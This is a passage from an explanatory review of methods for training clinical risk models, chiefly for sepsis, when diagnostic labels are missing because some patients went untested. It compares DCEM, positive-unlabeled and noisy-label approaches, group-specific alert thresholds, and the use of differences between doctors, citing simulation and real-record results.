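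It is unclear which of these situations applies to sepsis. Black patients have fewer cultures and fewer sepsis labels per visit than White patients. If they also have less true sepsis per visit, DCEM would have little to correct in the ranking. The experiments also simulated far larger testing gaps than the one measured in Boston, where White patients had about 1.08 times as many cultures as matched Black patients. The smallest unequal ratio in the experiments was 1.5.

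### Results on intensive care records

The second test used real patients from MIMIC-III. The task was to separate patients who met the Sepsis-3 criteria 3 to 11 hours after their first recorded measurement from those who never developed sepsis. Excluding patients with other onset times left 5,301 Black and White patients. The model received 13 inputs from the first three hours, such as the highest lactate and the lowest blood pressure.

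About 90% of these patients had a blood culture, so Chang and Wiens treated the recorded labels as correct. To simulate testing bias, they invented a rule for who counted as tested, based on breathing rate and blood pressure, with a different cut-off for each group. They set everyone else's label to negative. They tried 11 ways of weighting the two signs.

In the main setting, the rule selected four times as many patients for testing as had sepsis, and it selected one group 1.5 times as often as the other. DCEM's median AUC was 0.620, compared with 0.633 for a model trained on the true labels. The next best method after DCEM was DragonNet, with a median AUC of 0.593. DragonNet adjusts predictions by the estimated effect of a patient's group on testing.

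Three methods had a smaller median ROC gap than DCEM, whose gap was 0.105. Group peer loss, a method for learning from wrong labels, had a gap of 0.070, a model trained on only one of the two groups had 0.082, and DragonNet had 0.088. The single-group model's AUC was 0.342, worse than random scoring, so its small gap means only that it performed about equally badly on both groups. Group peer loss's AUC varied by 0.182 across the 11 rules, compared with 0.065 for DCEM.

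DCEM also had a smaller ROC gap than the model trained on the true labels, so a small gap does not prove that a method has recovered those labels. Because the model trained on the true labels still had a gap, part of the gap must come from something other than missing labels, such as a difference in how easy sepsis is to recognize in each group.

We can learn little from the experiment about patients like Beth. The hidden labels mostly belonged to patients whose doctors had suspected infection and taken a culture. The invented rule used breathing rate and blood pressure, which the model also received, so tested and untested patients with the same inputs were comparable by design. The test set had only about 1,060 patients, and even the model trained on the true labels was weak, with an AUC of 0.633.

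### Methods that assume a pattern in the missing labels

Many methods for learning from positive and unlabeled data assume that every septic patient has the same chance c of a label. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) calls this assumption rarely realistic in clinical data. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* proves that when it fails, patients of a given kind are over- or underrepresented among the labeled positives by a factor of e(x) ÷ c, where e(x) is their chance of a label and c is now the average chance across all septic patients. Suppose half of septic patients have clear signs and a 90% chance of a label, and the other half have vague signs and a 30% chance. The average is 60%, so patients with clear signs make up 0.5 × 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 75%, of the labeled cases. A model trained as if the labeled cases were typical will be biased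 toward clear signs.

Newer methods estimate e(x) and the risk together. The two are hard to separate when they depend on the same features. Patients with fever, for example, are more likely both to have sepsis and to have a culture taken. Because these are positive-unlabeled methods, they also group patients whom doctors tested and found not to be septic with untested patients, which discards fairly reliable negative labels.

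Methods for noisy labels assume instead that some labels are wrong at a steady rate. Group peer loss lets the rate differ between groups but assumes that, within a group, doctors are equally likely to miss any septic patient. Another method, SELF, filters out labels that conflict with the model's own predictions. In the simulation, SELF came close to DCEM on the ROC gap (0.034) but had an AUC of only 0.677. If doctors mostly miss patients with vague signs, the wrong labels are consistent with one another, so a filter for inconsistent labels will remove few of them.

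A hospital could also keep the model unchanged and set a different alert threshold for each group. In the earlier example, doctors tested 90% of group 0 and 75% of group 1. Lowering group 1's threshold from 5% to 4.2% (5% × 0.75 ÷ 0.90) would trigger alerts for both groups at the same true risk. The hospital would need to know each group's probability of testing among septic patients, and the software would have to use each patient's group.

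*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) shows that training can sometimes find the right thresholds without those probabilities, by requiring equal sensitivity in both groups as measured on the biased labels. If the missing labels are a random share of a group's positives, the labeled positives are still a fair sample, so sensitivity measured on them is correct. The paper proves that the most accurate model meeting this requirement on the biased data is also the best model for the true data, if the labels are not too noisy and the correctly labeled group is large enough.

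*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) goes through the proof, which requires that the ideal model already has equal sensitivity in both groups and that nobody's risk falls in a band between a low value and a high one. Emergency patients' risks of sepsis have no such gap, and the missing labels probably aren't a random share. In the earlier audit example, measured sensitivity was already equal in both groups although true sensitivity was not, so requiring equal measured sensitivity would have changed nothing.

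### Reconstructing the disease over time

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues use the severity of a disease at diagnosis as evidence of how long doctors missed it. Their method models each patient as moving through three hidden stages: no disease, early disease and late disease. In each period, the patient's probability of being tested depends on the stage and on characteristics such as sex or diabetes. The method finds the rates of progression and testing that best explain the recorded tests. It then estimates who would have been diagnosed if doctors had tested everyone as often as a well-monitored reference group, adds those diagnoses to the data, and trains an ordinary model on the result.

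In the simulation, the correction made predicted cases match observed cases in the undertested group. It was less accurate when its assumptions failed. When tests missed 10% of early cases, the group still had 20% more cases than predicted. When the disease progressed faster in the undertested group, the correction overshot, and the group had 10% fewer cases than predicted.

The researchers then applied the method to kidney disease records from 123,460 British volunteers. Patients with diabetes had ten times the odds of a urine test in any six months, and women had about 30% lower odds than men. The correction lowered the ratio of observed to predicted cases among patients without diabetes from 1.55 to 1.01. But the same model that corrected the training data also supplied the "observed" cases, so the ratio of 1.01 shows that the method is self-consistent but doesn't show that it identified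 patients who really had kidney disease.

The method suits slow diseases that only get worse, so it does not fit sepsis directly. The idea could still be useful, because if patients in one group arrive in septic shock more often, doctors may be missing that group's milder cases.

### Signs that never reach the record

Weighting, training on tested patients and DCEM all assume that patients with the same recorded inputs have the same risk, whether or not a doctor tested them. The main objection to these methods is that doctors also use unrecorded signs to decide whom to test.

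If doctors read those signs well, correcting the labels can do more harm than leaving them alone. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients with identical records, the true risk was 6%, but 36% of the tested patients were septic. A model trained on tested patients would predict 36% for everyone. DCEM would start from the same figure, and its E-step would assign a 36% risk to each of the 8,520 untested patients, only 60 of whom were septic. Treating untested patients as negative would give 5.4%, close to the true 6%.

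The simplest approach is to add more of what doctors see to the data, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer did when they included electrocardiograms in their model of heart disease. Other methods assume that some information will always be missing and use knowledge from other sources.

Balachandar and colleagues add an unrecorded factor Z to the model. A patient's risk score r is a weighted sum of the recorded inputs plus Z, and the chance of a test depends on r and on other influences such as screening policy or unequal access. Because Z affects both risk and testing, untested patients can have a lower risk than tested patients with the same record. The data alone do little to determine the size of this difference, so the researchers impose two constraints.

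- The prevalence constraint fixes the overall rate of the disease at a known value. In the breast cancer study, 51% of the women had a mammogram within ten years and 3% of those had cancer. National statistics put the overall rate at 2%, so the rate among untested women must be about 1%.
- The expertise constraint assumes that some characteristics affect testing only through risk. The researchers allowed age, genetic risk, race and social position to influence testing in other ways, but not the remaining inputs.

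With the prevalence constraint, the model learned a plausible link between age and cancer. The unrecorded factor, Z, mattered a great deal and was associated with family history of breast cancer, which the model had not seen. Among women in the highest fifth of estimated Z, 15.6% had a family history, compared with 7.5% in the lowest fifth.

For sepsis, the prevalence constraint requires a rate that doesn't depend on what clinicians noticed, and nobody has one. If a developer used the recorded sepsis rate instead, the constraint would force the model to predict that untested patients don't have sepsis.

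### Using the differences between doctors

Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, rely on the chance assignment of patients to decision-makers who test at different rates. If assignment is random and affects the label only through testing, the risk for a given set of inputs is

risk = Cov(tested and septic, doctor) ÷ Cov(tested, doctor)

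where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities vary together. With two teams, this is the difference in cases found divided by the difference in patients tested. In the earlier example of two emergency teams with 1,000 patients each, the second team took 50 more cultures than the first and found 6 more septic patients. The formula treats that 12% as the risk of all the patients, not only of the extra ones tested.

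That step requires the difference between the teams' testing to be unrelated to patients' unrecorded risk. The two are probably related, because the second team's extra cultures would go to patients who looked worse than those it didn't test. Chen and colleagues describe the conditions for an exact answer as overly strong, and also calculate the range of risks consistent with the data when those conditions are dropped. Here, for every 1,000 patients, the second team found 36 cases and left 850 patients untested, so the true number of cases lies between 36 and 886. Their method then trains the model to do as well as possible in the worst case within the range, but a range this wide gives the model little to learn from.

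*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* similarly concludes that the data can only narrow the answer to a range if the decision-maker sees more than the record contains. An exact answer requires overlap and labels that are missing at random given the record.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) also studies cardiac arrest, where unmeasured bedside factors make the usual assumptions hard to justify. Its source of outside information is experts' assessments of what would have happened to the patients under different treatment. The equivalent for sepsis is training on labels from chart review, but reviewers read only what the treating staff wrote.

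### Tests on people who really went untested

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from data in which researchers simulated the missing tests, because real records don't contain the results of tests that clinicians never ordered. For example, *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) includes an experiment on real intensive care records in which a label exists only if clinicians ordered a particular blood test, such as troponin, within a set time. The researchers could compare the methods with each other but couldn't check their predictions for untested patients against true results.

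The breast cancer study's predictions for untested women could be partly checked because some of these women returned for a later visit. Among them, 4.1% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk had developed cancer in the later period, compared with 1.6% of the lowest fifth. The model's AUC was 0.63 for both tested and untested women, similar to that of established breast cancer calculators. This is good evidence that the method can rank untested people by risk, although women who return may differ from those who don't.

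The closest thing to a full trial of these methods used data from UK Biobank, which tested everyone's blood. Jeong and colleagues trained models on recorded diagnoses, then corrected the predictions for each person's estimated chance of having a record. The corrected models found more undiagnosed kidney disease and anemia than the uncorrected ones, and more diabetes with one of the two kinds of model they tried. But they never did better than models trained directly on the blood results, and they did worse for diabetes and, with one kind of model, for anemia. The researchers also used those blood results to estimate the chance of a record, and a hospital would not have them for every patient.

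They then repeated the comparison using blood results from a random 10% of the people in the training data. For diabetes and kidney disease, using these results to correct a model trained on diagnoses worked as well as training a model on them directly, and for anemia direct training worked better. Nobody has published a similar trial for sepsis, where physicians would still have to judge which patients had it even with a full set of blood results.
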